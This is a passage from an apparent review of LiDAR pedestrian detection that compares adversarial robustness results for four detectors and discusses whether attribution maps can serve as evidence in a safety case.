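Using attribution maps to analyze a missed pedestrian requires knowing that the pedestrian was there. Annotators label pedestrians in test data, but scans recorded on the road have no labels. Cameras can help because they detect some objects that LiDAR detectors miss. A fleet operator could save the scans in which the camera detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR detector doesn't, and place boxes at the pedestrian's location for later analysis.

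### Changing the scan instead of explaining it

Robustness tests alter the input and count the detector's errors. Corruption tests imitate problems such as fog or lost points. Adversarial tests use an algorithm to search for the changes that most degrade detection. Both count missed objects, the errors that attribution maps handle worst.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports five attacks on four detectors, using nuScenes and Waymo. PointPillars and CenterPoint are older designs. PillarNeSt is a newer pillar-based detector, and FocalFormer3D combines voxels with a transformer that looks for objects the detector would otherwise miss. Four of the attacks use knowledge of the detector's internals to add, delete or shift points, or to disrupt the features inside the network. The fifth is a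 black-box attack, which needs only the detector's outputs. The table gives the loss of average precision on nuScenes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together, as a percentage of each detector's original precision.

| | Points added | Points deleted | Points shifted | Features disrupted | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 36.5 | 17.7 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 1.0 |
| PillarNeSt | 54.8 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 19.4 | 0.4 |
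| CenterPoint | 21.9 | 31.7 | 85.8 | 41.9 | 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 31.8 | 34.8 | 81.5 | 30.1 | 2.6 |

The two voxel-based detectors lost more than 80% of their precision when the attack shifted points, while the two pillar-based detectors lost the most when it added points. Relative losses can make a weak detector look better than it is, and PointPillars starts with a mean average precision of only 35.9 over all classes, compared with 70.5 for FocalFormer3D. But the difference in losses from shifted points is large enough that PointPillars still comes out ahead. Applying those losses to the overall figures gives a rough estimate of about 27 for PointPillars and about 13 for FocalFormer3D.

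Most of the additional errors were missed objects. Chandorkar and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector misclassified an object or its confidence fell below 0.15, and they excluded objects the detector had already missed in the original scan. Shifting points succeeded about 70% of the time on average, and adding or deleting points succeeded about half the time. Objects within 20 m were no safer than distant ones when the attack shifted points or disrupted features. An engineer who had looked only at attribution maps of correctly detected pedestrians would have had no reason to expect these results.

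The results also provide a check on attribution maps. Chandorkar and colleagues divided each object's points into an outer shell and an inner part, using a box with 80% of the original dimensions. On a car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide, the shell is 39 cm thick at each end and 16 cm thick at each side, so it contains the corners. Among the combinations of detector and attack that they examined most closely, deleting inner points did considerably more damage than deleting outer ones. FFAM's maps of SECOND emphasise the corners, so one would expect the opposite from them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different detectors, but running the same deletion test on SECOND would show whether the corners matter as much as its maps suggest.

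Robustness tests can show that a detector fails without showing why. Chandorkar and colleagues think that the detectors memorise typical shapes and point densities, and that FocalFormer3D's attention carries disturbances from distant points into the features of other objects. They didn't test either explanation separately. Attribution maps made before and after an attack could show whether distant points had gained influence. It would be more direct to restrict the attack to points near the object and check whether it did less damage.

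These tests can also be unrealistic, because an attacker who can shift any point in the scan can change it more than rain or a roadside laser could. The black-box attack, which needs less knowledge of the detector, reduced precision by no more than 2.6%, so large losses under the other attacks don't indicate how often the detector would fail on the road. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark, simulates injecting and removing LiDAR points in Waymo sequences, with limits based on what attackers' hardware can do. Corruption tests are closer to everyday conditions, but the choice of corruptions matters. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception* reports one score for a mixture of six types, so an engineer can't tell whether one type causes most of the errors.

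Robustness tests are useful in a safety case because they produce an error rate under a stated condition, but they cover only the conditions someone thought to include. An attribution map that highlights number plates could lead an engineer to add a test with dirty plates, which a standard list of weather effects would leave out.

### More assurance or false confidence

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) show where explanations could serve as evidence in the safety case for a system that advises doctors on taking patients off a ventilator. They argue that explanations are useful because a learned model has no clear specification to check it against. An expert can use an explanation to judge whether the model uses sensible factors, which accuracy figures don't show. They conclude that explanations are valuable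 but not sufficient by themselves. Beemelmanns and colleagues make a similar argument for driving, where they expect explanations to support debugging, audits and human oversight.

By contrast, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods can't be relied on to explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to establish safety. Xing and Lagniez's warning about their own point-cloud explanations is consistent with this view.

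Attribution maps are most likely to mislead a safety case when any map can be interpreted as support for the claim. If the map highlights a pedestrian's shoulders, a reviewer can take it as proof that the detector recognises bodies. If it highlights the ground, the reviewer can decide that the detector sensibly uses the gap in LiDAR returns behind the person. A developer can guard against this by writing down, before making the maps, which results would lead to rejecting the claim.

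How much a good map should reassure anyone depends on how often a bad detector would produce one too. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the detector relies on nearby objects. A detector that relies on the body gives a good map 95% of the time, and one that relies on nearby objects gives one 60% of the time. After seeing a good map, the engineer should put the chance of a bad detector at

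$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 6.6\%.$$

This is only a small improvement on 10%, so a reviewer who treats the question as settled is overconfident. If a bad detector gave a good map only 5% of the time, the chance that the detector is bad would fall to 0.6%, and the map would be strong evidence.

Both sides of the debate could therefore be right about different methods. To find out which side is right about a given method, researchers could adapt Adebayo and colleagues' image experiment to LiDAR. They could add a small post beside most of the pedestrians in the training data, confirm that the trained detector depends on the posts, and count how often engineers who don't know what to look for discover this dependence from the maps. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on a LiDAR detector, so the 60% in the example could be far too high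 or far too low.
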